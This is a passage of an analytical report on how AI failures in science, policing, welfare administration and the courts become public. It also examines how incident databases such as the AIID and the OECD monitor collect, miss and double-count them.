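Topaz and colleagues can identify each fake they counted, while Zhao and colleagues can only estimate a total. That estimate could include some real works missing from the indexes, if authors now cite such works more often than they used to. The true figure for medicine may lie between the two counts, but if Zhao and colleagues are right, the Lancet audit caught only about one fake in 20.

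Later evidence is more limited. *Testing Our Foundations* (September 2026), a study of computing education research, confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers after checking 464 candidates by hand. The number in the proceedings of the field's main conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. This trend may soon reverse because newer models invent fewer references, although those already published will remain. Gubailovsky reported in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026) that the newest of 20 language models in a Stanford test almost never invented references.

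### The 45 papers with any action

Topaz and colleagues searched the Retraction Watch Database and other sources for publishers' responses. As of February 2026, 98.4% of the flagged papers had neither a correction nor a retraction. Publishers may have corrected or retracted some of the other 1.6%, about 45 papers, for reasons unrelated to the references.

The 1.6% figure is low partly because the papers were new. If the archive's papers were spread evenly over the period, about three-quarters of the flagged ones date from 2025 or 2026. A publisher can't correct a paper from January 2026 by February unless somebody complains at once. A fairer test would follow the 2023 papers separately, but Topaz and colleagues don't seem to have published that breakdown. The figure also covers only papers the audit flagged, and the share could be higher or lower among affected papers it missed.

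Readers may already have flagged a paper that its journal hasn't corrected. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist, has used PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research, to report more than 500 papers with faulty identifiers. The site includes warnings that don't appear in the journals.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count since May. After the letter came out, Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers "remain in the literature without correction", but that figure dates from February. The evidence since then consists of single cases. In November 2025 a pharmacy journal, DARU, published a paper citing a Nature article that its supposed author, Retraction Watch cofounder Ivan Oransky, never wrote. PubPeer users found four other references that did not seem to exist, and within weeks the journal added a note promising appropriate action. A year later it had not updated the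 article, according to *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). The journal's editor-in-chief is also the paper's last author, as Retraction Watch noted in *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*.

Correction can be much faster. In January 2026 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received an alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognize the reference and reported it on PubPeer, and the journal corrected it in March. One of the paper's authors told Nature that a language model had suggested the citation.

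Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argue that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, but Topaz prefers a correction when only one or two fake references appear and they are incidental to the findings. Either response would be public, but most of these papers have so far received neither.

### Fakes that journals catch in private

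Journals catch some fake references before publication, and those leave no public record. Topaz began the audit after a journal's editor found a nonexistent reference in a commentary he had polished with a chatbot, even though he had checked the references himself. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Nature that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

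How many invented references journals catch overall is disputed. Grounded AI's chief executive says its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests publishers catch most of them. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references survived. Both could be right, because Zhao and colleagues followed only papers that a journal eventually published and couldn't see the ones editors rejected. Editors may reject many papers with invented references but rarely fix the references in those they accept.

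### What carries over to courts

Each of the 53 NeurIPS papers had passed review by three to five experts. Reviewers judge whether the research is sound and gain little from looking up every reference. Other people who might object, such as researchers credited with work they never did, often don't find out. When the editor of Disability Studies Quarterly wrote to tell scholars they had been falsely cited, Retraction Watch thought it unusual enough for a story, *Above and beyond* (2026).

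A lawyer who finds an invented case in an opponent's brief can use it to win. Courts should therefore catch a larger share of fakes than journals do, at least when both sides have lawyers. Zhao and colleagues, however, list legal filings among the documents where such errors are probably more common and less likely to be corrected than in science, because science has better indexes. They don't account for the opposing lawyer, so their argument is more convincing for uncontested matters such as default judgments.

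The 1.6% figure doesn't apply to courts, hospitals or government offices. It measures how often publishers had formally acted on mostly recent papers. A judge's ruling on a brief is a different kind of event, and different people push for it.

The method would apply to legal citations better than the figure for medical papers would. An American case citation gives a volume and page, which identify a case much as a PubMed identifier identifies a paper, so the same check would have caught *Varghese*, whose citation led to a different case. An auditor could also count citations that lead to no source, which Topaz and colleagues had to leave out.

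Neither audit would catch a real source cited for something it doesn't support. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI citations are the "bigger and more important problem" in science, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

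## How do AI failures in government come to light?

Most known AI failures in government were exposed by someone outside the agency, such as a welfare claimant, reporter, academic or opponent in court. Readers can discover false text in a published document within weeks, because anyone can read it and look up the sources. But a wrong decision about one person can stay hidden for years, because the agency keeps the file and the person may never learn that software played a part.

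### The arrest of Kimberlee Williams

Police use facial recognition to compare a photo of an unknown suspect with a large collection of photos of known people. The software, which relies on machine learning, returns the faces that look most similar, and an investigator decides whether to investigate any of the people shown.

On 23 June 2021, guards at a military base in Oklahoma checked the ID of Kimberlee Williams, who was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery. They found warrants for her arrest in Maryland, where someone had impersonated bank customers and withdrawn thousands of dollars. Williams had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges, and she lost her job.

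In *More than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Yu and Wessler trace how Williams's name got onto the warrants. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image to an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photo. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams. Police did not tell the court about the software when they applied for a warrant.

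The link to AI had largely disappeared from the paperwork before her arrest. The case became public in April 2026, almost five years later, when the ACLU and its Maryland branch wrote to the three police departments on her behalf.

Yu and Wessler list Williams as the 14th person known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States because police relied on a false match. By 10 June the number was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Public counts lag behind the arrests. In October 2024 the Washington Post knew of at least seven, but police had by then arrested ten of the 14 people on the ACLU's later list. Alain Vizcay Osorio is missing from the April list, although police in Kentucky arrested him in 2024 and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025. His case drew attention in November 2026, when a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective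 go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

### Reporters and the Miami search logs

Williams's lawyers exposed one false match. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) investigated how often police conceal their use of the software. Reporters spent six months asking more than 100 police departments for records, but only 30 supplied arrest records, which covered more than 1,000 investigations. The reporters then searched court files and contacted defendants or their lawyers, most of whom did not know that police had used facial recognition.

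Miami's police had kept detailed logs since 2020. Over four years they ran 2,500 searches, and the cases involved produced at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. By the Post's count, only one in 16 of the people arrested had learned about the software. The county's chief public defender didn't know which of his own clients it had helped to identify until the reporters showed him a list. (The police replied that they had used some searches for other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts, but did not say how many.)

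Some police departments leave reporters little record of their use of facial recognition. In Coral Springs, Florida, every search result came with an instruction not to document the lead. Elsewhere, officers wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". In Louisiana, a detective swore that a "credible source", which was in fact a facial recognition match, had pointed him to Randal Quran Reid, a man in Atlanta who then spent six days in jail.

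The Post's investigation showed that police had hidden their use of the tool, which deprived defendants of a chance to challenge it. The investigation did not determine how many of the 186 arrests were mistakes. After seeing the findings, Miami's police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure, but the state attorney's office would not commit to reviewing all 186 cases.

### Fifteen arrests and how many searches?

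Official figures on facial recognition searches are patchy. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, covers seven federal law enforcement agencies, and other numbers come from individual police forces. New York's figure comes from the Atlas of Surveillance's *New York Police Department*, Detroit's from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and Florida's from older documents cited by Best Practice AI.

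| Who searched | Period | Searches | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six federal agencies | October 2019 to March 2022 | About 63,000 | Not counted |
| New York police | 2019 | 9,850 requests | 2,510 possible matches |
| Miami police | Four years to 2024 | 2,500 | At least 186 arrests |
| Detroit police | 2025 | 9 | 1 lead |
| Florida agencies | Before 2020 | About 8,000 a month | Not counted |

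The ACLU's 15 known arrests resulted mostly from state and local investigations from 2019 onward, so dividing them by the 63,000 federal searches, which gives one in 4,200, does not produce a meaningful rate. GAO counted only federal searches made through commercial and nonprofit services over two and a half years, and some of those searches were for victims of crimes such as child abuse. At 8,000 searches a month, Florida alone would exceed the federal total in eight months.

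Arrests that follow a match would make a better denominator, since a search that produces no lead can't lead to anyone being jailed. Nobody seems to have a national count of such arrests. Miami had about one for every 13 searches.

The numerator is harder to determine. Suppose that nine of Miami's 186 arrests, about 5%, were of the wrong person. If only one in 16 of those people learned about the software, on average fewer than one could have blamed it. Miami does not appear on the ACLU's April list, which is what one would expect even with an error rate of 5%. An innocent person may have more reason than a guilty one to ask how police got their name, so the real chance of finding out is probably better than one in 16, but it is still too low to conclude from a lack of reported errors that the software is accurate.

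A wrong match can also end in a guilty plea. Francisco Arteaga spent four years in jail awaiting trial for a robbery in New Jersey. In June 2023, an appeals court ruled that he was entitled to information about the facial recognition search that had helped identify him. The New York police, who had run the search, refused to provide it, and prosecutors reduced the charges. Arteaga maintains that he is innocent, but told the Post that he pleaded guilty to get back to his two children. Nobody has shown that the match was wrong, and after the plea there was no trial to test it.

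When prosecutors drop a charge, the evidence of an AI failure can disappear too. Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, spent a night in jail in 2024 after a false match linked him to a crime more than 300 miles away. The authorities have since erased the record of his arrest, which helps him but makes such cases harder to count from official files.

Many of the people on the ACLU's list also had unusually strong evidence of their innocence. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, Michael Oliver had tattooed arms, and four others lived far from the crime. An innocent person who had the culprit's build, lived nearby and was home alone at the time would lack such evidence, and would be much less likely to get the charge dropped, attract a lawyer and end up on the list.

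Police forces often say that the software only supplies leads. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* page states that nobody "has ever been arrested solely based on a facial recognition search". Officials told the city council in February 2025 that the tool had caused no wrongful convictions, according to citymeetings.nyc's *False positive rates and addressing misidentification in facial recognition* (2025). Two months later, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the man they wanted, and he spent two days in jail. His arrest became public that August, as Cranmore reported in *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny* (2025).

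An arrest like his isn't a wrongful conviction, and the word "solely" excludes any case in which a detective gets a witness to confirm the match. That confirmation is often weak, because the software picks people who resemble the suspect, and a witness who sees one of them beside random strangers in a photo lineup is likely to choose the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to such lineups. The 15 arrests are therefore failures of police work as well as software. A count of software errors alone would be much larger, because most of the faces any search returns belong to the wrong people.

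Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded incidents as a lower bound on harm, and the figure of 15 is best read that way too. It can't be used to estimate the true number, which could be 30 or 3,000.

### Robodebt, exposed by the people who received the letters

From July 2015, Australia's welfare agency compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. It paid benefits fortnightly, so it divided the annual income by 26 and assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. The agency automated most of the process in 2016. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

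For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and truthfully report no income while she claims benefits for the other half. The system averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then counts A$13,000 as income she failed to report while on benefits, and she must find old payslips to prove otherwise.

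Robodebt used no machine learning. It applied a simple rule to two sets of records, and the rule was wrong for anyone with irregular work. The AI Incident Database still lists it, which makes sense for learning from automated decisions but not for measuring how often AI models fail.

Recipients noticed the false debts immediately, but each saw only their own letter. The wider problem became public in December 2016 and January 2017, when claimants compared their stories online and reporters covered them. The government still kept the scheme going for almost three more years. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged income did not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The agency could have appealed to a higher level, where decisions were public, but it didn't, and it kept sending letters to other people.

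The first test case in the Federal Court nearly ended in the same way. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and the agency dropped her debt. In the case of a second claimant, Deanna Amato, the government conceded in court in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. A class action then established that the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

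Claimants and the court exposed Robodebt, but only after the agency had settled two cases individually. Settling cases one at a time is a common way for a public body to keep a systematic error off the record without lying about it.

### The Dutch childcare scandal, exposed by journalists and MPs

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

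In 2013 the authority introduced machine learning to part of this system, with a risk model that learned from past applications which new ones were likely to contain errors. Staff investigated the parents with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials, however, made the demand for money by applying a rigid rule, under which a parent who had failed to pay or document a small part of the childcare costs could lose the entire year's benefit. They also investigated whole childminding agencies on suspicion of fraud and stopped payments to the parents who used them. The rule would have ruined families even if the model had been accurate or officials had picked parents at random.

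Parents went to court, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. People outside the courts had to expose the scandal. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for a group of parents, kept asking for their files. The national ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of about 230 families in August 2017. From September 2018, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published leaked and official documents, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, questioned ministers. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

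The AI model was the hardest part of the scandal to see from outside, and it attracted attention last. The Dutch Data Protection Authority confirmed in July 2020 that the model used nationality, seven years after the tax authority introduced it and nearly three years after the ombudsman's report. Parents could see that they had lost their benefits, but they couldn't tell from a letter demanding money why the tax authority had chosen to investigate them.

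### One reader of a Deloitte report

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of. The book did not exist, and Rudge found around 20 errors, including references to invented academic work and a made-up quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case.

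The *Australian Financial Review* published his findings in August. In October the department replaced the report with a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to refund the final installment of its fee. Deloitte and the department said the recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, but readers can't easily check it when the evidence cited for a recommendation does not exist.

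This failure became public in less than two months because the department put the report online and a specialist happened to read the references. The officials who commissioned the report had apparently not checked them. Outside specialists can't read a consultant's report that stays inside a ministry, and governments buy a lot of advice that they never publish.

### Opponents who check the government's briefs

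Court filings by government lawyers are also public, and the opposing party has a reason to read them closely. In December 2025 Rudy Renfer, a lawyer in a federal prosecutor's office in North Carolina, was defending the Department of Defense when he accidentally saved another document over a draft brief. He testified that he "panicked" and used AI to catch up. That same month Derence Fivehouse, who was suing the department without a lawyer over its coverage of weight-loss drugs, told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed several cases.

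Fivehouse was an unusual self-represented litigant. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* notes that he is a retired Air Force colonel and an attorney.

Establishing that AI had caused the errors took longer. According to the order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, Renfer first called them "clerical in nature" and offered a replacement brief. At a hearing on 10 March 2026, he read a statement that accepted responsibility but again did not mention AI. He admitted using it only when the judge, Robert Numbers, questioned him about the false passages one by one. The head of Renfer's office said this was the first he had heard of it. Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* reports that Numbers publicly reprimanded Renfer but did not fine him, noting that losing his career had already cost him far more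 than the usual fine.

Numbers also observed that the brief's legal arguments were valid even though its quotations were not. A judge who already knew the law could have agreed with the government without reading the cases. If Numbers had accepted the first explanation, the episode would have been recorded as a clerical error, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1434* would probably not exist.

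In a Michigan immigration matter in July 2026, Chief Judge Hala Jarbou noted that a case cited by the government was likely AI-generated. She warned that the government "must ensure its future filings" contain no nonexistent case law, Axios reported. *US Judge Rebukes DOJ for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citation* (2026) is dated 16 July, so the OECD's monitor picked up the incident almost at once.

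### How long each failure stayed hidden

| Failure | Began | Became public | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams's arrest | June 2021 | April 2026 | 4 years 10 months | ACLU lawyers |
| Undisclosed face searches in Miami | 2020 | October 2024 | About 4 years | Reporters, from police records |
| Robodebt's false debts | July 2015 | December 2016 | 17 months | Claimants and reporters |
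| Nationality in the Dutch risk model | 2013 | July 2020 | About 7 years | Data protection regulator, after press coverage |
| Invented sources in Deloitte's report | July 2025 | August 2025 | Under 2 months | An academic |
| False quotations in *Fivehouse* | December 2025 | December 2025 | Days | The opponent |

How long a failure takes to become public depends on what counts as public. Robodebt's delay is given here as 17 months, but it would be more than four years if counted until the government conceded in court. Renfer's use of AI took about 11 weeks to come out.

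The cases that surfaced quickly all involve text that outsiders could read and check. In the slow ones, an agency used software to make or support decisions about individuals, and outsiders needed internal records to learn how it was used. Six cases can't prove a general rule, but the reason for the difference is simple. If the pattern holds, the public record will include many bad footnotes while more serious failures take longer to appear. Delays are known only for failures that became public. A wrongful arrest from 2024 would become public in 2029 if it took as long to surface as Williams's.

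### What inventories, registers and auditors record

Several governments require agencies to list the AI they use. In December 2023 GAO reported that 20 of 23 US federal agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses, but that 15 of the 20 had given incomplete or inaccurate information. Britain made its algorithm register mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 records in it in January 2025. The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 public bodies, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these were in the public register that the government had set up after the childcare scandal.

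These registers have grown since, and a complete one would let a claimant or a reporter learn that a system exists. But it still wouldn't reveal many failures. An entry typically describes a system's purpose, its data and the risks its owners foresee, so an official could fill in every field correctly without mentioning anyone the system had harmed. Robodebt would have looked harmless in a register, as a tool for comparing income reports with tax data.

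Agencies also can't list AI systems they don't know their employees use. GAO (2021) told federal agencies to track which outside facial recognition systems their employees used. At the time, only one agency had a way to do this, according to FEDweek. Another told the auditors that its staff used none, then polled them and found they had run more than 1,000 searches. Two years later, GAO found that headquarters officials at three agencies, including the Secret Service, hadn't known about their employees' searches because the employees had signed up for free trials. Customs and Border Protection couldn't say how many searches its staff had run, so the total of 63,000 covers only six of the seven agencies.

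GAO's auditors investigated facial recognition without waiting for complaints, and found far more use of it than the agencies had known about. They examined searches, training and privacy rules, but did not trace searches to arrests to check whether police had the right person, so even the best official review of facial recognition contains no error rate.

New York's inspector general could not audit the police's facial recognition searches, partly because staff altered the submitted images before running them, as Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* explains. A city law requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, and the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD’s Response to the POST Act* (2022) criticized the force for grouping related tools in a way that limits public oversight.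 The facial recognition policy largely complied with the law but contained little information about how police used the tool. In *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (August 2025), public defenders at the Legal Aid Society asked the inspector general's office for an investigation.

Freedom-of-information laws can reveal what an agency leaves out of its own account, but slowly. Amnesty International's *USA* (2025) reports that Amnesty and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, fought the city's police for five years to obtain more than 2,700 documents. JURIST's *Rights groups claim 2,700 NYPD documents disclosed in lawsuit reveal ‘surveillance abuses’* adds that a court ordered the disclosure in 2022 and the groups published the records in November 2025. Few people who suspect that software has harmed them can wait that long or pay for lawyers.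 Requests also fail when officers have followed an instruction to write nothing down.

In June 2024, Detroit police settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested in 2020, and agreed to review cases from 2017 to 2023 in which they had used facial recognition. They must notify a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence, Fortune (2024) reported. Because the review starts from police files, it could identify people who pleaded guilty or never learned that the software was used. But the police judge their own cases, and they might still consider an arrest proper if a witness picked an innocent person from a lineup after a false match.

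## How are AI incident databases filled, and what do they leave out?

People who want an overall picture of AI failures tend to start with incident databases, because these cover every field, while dockets, device reports and police files each cover one kind of failure. Volunteers supply the news articles in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and software collects them for the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Both databases miss some failures and count others more than once.

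### Volunteers and editors at the AIID

Anyone can propose an entry through a web form by supplying the text, title, author and date of a news article or other public document. An editor then decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors. Is there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system? Did that system help cause the event? Was anyone harmed, or nearly harmed? Does at least one source support the essential facts?

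Sullivan & Cromwell's bankruptcy motion, which the guide uses as an example, passes all five tests. The law firm filed it with a court on a known day, admitted that it contained AI errors, and left the judge and the other side to deal with them. If the firm's lawyers had caught the errors in a draft, editors would normally treat them as a product error and not record an incident.

Next the editor searches for an existing entry on the same event. An article about a later lawsuit, fine or apology is added to that entry as another report, and only a separate event gets its own incident number. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, dates the event, and names the people or organizations that built the system, those that used it and those that were harmed. Editors don't investigate whether the allegations are true.

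The AI Incident Database's rules for what to include also change. Experts have never agreed on exactly what counts as AI, so the database uses what it calls "adaptive criteria", which grow as editors meet new cases. Editors might now accept an event they turned down in 2020, or reject one they would have accepted then.

Most submissions to the AIID come from a small group. Mengesha and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search foreign news.

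*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. It found that a handful of named contributors had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors.

The database's contents therefore depend partly on what these few people read and find interesting. Richards and colleagues counted seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, which police use to locate gunfire by sound, and suspect the cluster partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit. One prolific contributor described searching for more articles about an incident until new ones added nothing interesting or the contributor ran out of time. The number of articles in an entry, which ranged from 1 to 58, is therefore a poor measure of how much press coverage the incident received.

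### Software at the OECD

AIM has no volunteers reading the papers. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline that has run since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes the events that carry tags such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
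2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, hazards, in which it plausibly could, and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the most common answer becomes the event's label.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and other details from three articles, chosen by the rank of their outlets.
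5. Software finds the ten most similar entries already in AIM, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The pipeline runs daily on events one to four days old. It processes about 1,000 AI-related events each day and identifies around ten incidents or hazards, although the same OECD page elsewhere gives an average of 30.

Many of the hazards listed in AIM are not failures. In March 2026 AIM's software classified a story about the delivery and testing of autonomous military aircraft as a hazard, while recording that the story mentioned no harm or malfunction. The OECD displays the software's reasoning beside such entries, so readers can at least see why they were included.

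By mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. If both have kept growing at their earlier pace, by December the AIID would have about 1,650 incidents and AIM between 16,000 and 20,000 entries. (AIM's range is wide because of the OECD's two daily averages.)

A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is about the same size as the AIID. It also covers simple automated systems and disputes over transparency. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 1,478 AIAAIC entries with 1,200 from the AIID and 7,027 from AIM. They did not remove incidents that appear in more than one collection, so their total of 9,705 entries covers fewer than 9,705 events.

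### Six totals for one kind of harm

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for 2025 conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user towards suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Their result depends on what one counts.

| What is counted, for 2025 | Total |
|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 77 |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates and trend stories | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 12 |
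| Individual cases in the AIID | 6 |
| Instances of harm that the AIID's 12 entries stand for | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Conversations, estimated from OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use | About 4 million |

AIM's total falls from 77 to three partly because of its four-day window. The OECD acknowledges that articles published after the first four days are likely to become a separate event. A family may sue months after a death, and the company may settle a year later, with new articles each time. The comparison with existing entries should catch some of the resulting duplicates, but in this search it evidently missed many. By March 2026 AIM also had a category for updates on earlier incidents, which may help.

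The other cause is articles about a trend. An AIM entry dated 20 March 2026, titled "AI Misuse and Fraud Prevention in China's Financial and Social Platforms", covers scammers who impersonated analysts, others who got past biometric checks, and platforms' efforts to stop them. The entry summarizes many events but adds only one to a count of entries.

The AIID has fewer duplicates because editors attach later articles to the original entry, but its 12 matches are also a mixture of six individual cases, three safety tests in which researchers drew harmful replies from chatbots, and three broad stories. One broad story is about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many instances of harm each entry covered. That story and one other accounted for nearly all of the estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025. In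 a guide newer than this count, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep most laboratory tests and general patterns out of the incident list, so future entries may be more uniform.

A single entry can also cover more than a thousand failures at one institution. Richards and colleagues mention Incident 123, which concerns the sepsis model that missed 1,709 cases at the University of Michigan. The same database had 41 entries for Tesla crashes, so counting entries makes Tesla crashes look 41 times as common as missed sepsis cases.

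AIM also undercounts. After duplicates and trend stories were removed, it had three individual cases of chatbot-related self-harm in 2025, while the AIID had six despite being about a tenth of AIM's size. Mengesha and colleagues had filtered AIM's entries by type of system and harm before searching them, which may have removed some cases. Even so, AIM's much larger total is not evidence that it covers individual cases better.

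### The missing court rulings

Court cases give a more direct measure of what the AIID leaves out. Under its guide, a false citation becomes an incident once somebody files it in court, so most of the rulings on Damien Charlotin's list should qualify. That list had 1,455 rulings on 17 May 2026. At about the same time, the AIID had 1,460 incidents of every kind, including car crashes, deepfakes and wrongful arrests. Even if a third of those incidents had involved invented citations, which would be a surprisingly large share, and each had covered one ruling, the AIID would have lacked about two-thirds of Charlotin's list. A few broad entries might cover many rulings, but probably not enough to close the gap.

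A judge had already written about nearly all of these failures in a public document. They had passed the first four of the six filters between a failure and a public database, but were left out because nobody submitted them. The comparison can't separate rulings that no reporter covered from rulings that made the local news but that none of the AIID's contributors saw. It also doesn't show whether the missing rulings differ from the included ones, though a contributor is surely more likely to read about a famous firm than about a tenant who used a chatbot.

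### Which topics the news favors

In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, George Washington University students Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) used software to group the AIID's news articles by content and studied how the coverage had changed. Between 2015 and 2018, articles about robots and self-driving cars formed some of the largest groups. Coverage of robots then declined sharply, while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. By 2019 attention had moved towards systems that affect many people, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 ChatGPT and deepfakes led to many new reports.

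Deepfakes have since become one of the database's main subjects. In March 2025, Richards and colleagues found that both the maker and the user of the AI system were unknown in 9.4% of incidents, and that 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes. That is about 72 deepfake incidents, compared with the 41 Tesla crashes, and the count excludes deepfakes whose makers were known. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that deepfake videos outnumbered incidents from autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

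The contents of a database can't establish how journalists' interests changed. Stories about robots may have declined because reporters lost interest, because robots did less damage, or because the AIID's contributors were reading about other topics. Chen and colleagues attribute a dip in 2022 to the way the AIID collected its data, not to fewer incidents.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly sorts the media reports in AIM into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and some decline. However, a theme's share can fall while its number of entries rises. For example, using invented numbers, if health accounted for 100 of 1,000 entries one year and 150 of 3,000 the next, its share would halve from 10% to 5% even though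 the number of health entries grew by half.

Both studies measure what the press covered and what the databases captured. To measure bias, researchers would also need a list of failures compiled without relying on the news, so they could check which ones the press covered. The court comparison is a crude version of this for one kind of failure, and no one seems to have done the same across many kinds.

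Much of what researchers say about news selection is therefore informed assumption. Richards and colleagues write that the press favors surprising or controversial incidents, that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the news reach the AIID, and that almost all the articles submitted are in English. They cite earlier media scholarship for the first claim but give no figures for the other two. All three claims are believable, and the second is consistent with the court comparison, but none includes a figure that could be used to correct incident counts.

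### Children, deepfakes and dependence

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published in October 2026, covers 1,331 incidents involving minors, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two people read each incident and assigned it one main harm to the individual child and one main cause.

| How the researchers classified the incident | Incidents | Share of all 1,331 |
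|---|---|---|
| Harm: sexualization, such as fake nude images | 316 | 24% |
| Harm: sexual exploitation, such as trading such images | 131 | 10% |
| Harm: addiction or compulsive use | 79 | 6% |
| Cause: over-reliance, or a design that seems misleadingly human | 146 | 11% |

The two kinds of sexual harm together are recorded almost six times as often as addiction or compulsive use. The researchers warn against concluding that sexual harm is more common in children's lives, because slow harms such as dependence build up in private.

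One example of a sudden harm is from Almendralejo in Spain, where pupils used an app to turn ordinary photos of female classmates into fake nudes and passed them around. The case had identifiable victims and a date, and a prosecutor opened an inquiry. When a child spends a little more time with a chatbot each month, there is no comparable event to report, and the parents may not regard it as an AI failure.

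Dependence on AI is sometimes recorded because of the harm it leads to. In another of the study's examples, a 14-year-old formed a relationship with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers coded each incident by its reported outcome, so they classified the harm as loss of life and included the attachment only under the cause. Other cases of dependence may have been classified the same way. Over-reliance or misleading design was the main cause of 146 incidents, but the main harm was psychological in only 49 of them.

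The explanation is convincing, but the study doesn't measure how many cases of dependence are missing. That would take a separate count of dependent children, perhaps from a survey, to compare with the 79 incidents. The available figures measure use of AI companions, which are chatbots designed for conversations that feel personal. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers used them regularly, which would be roughly ten million people. If one in 10,000 of them had become dependent, there would be about 1,000 cases in the United States alone, compared with 79 incidents from all countries and years. But using a companion isn't a harm in itself, and nobody knows the true rate of dependence.

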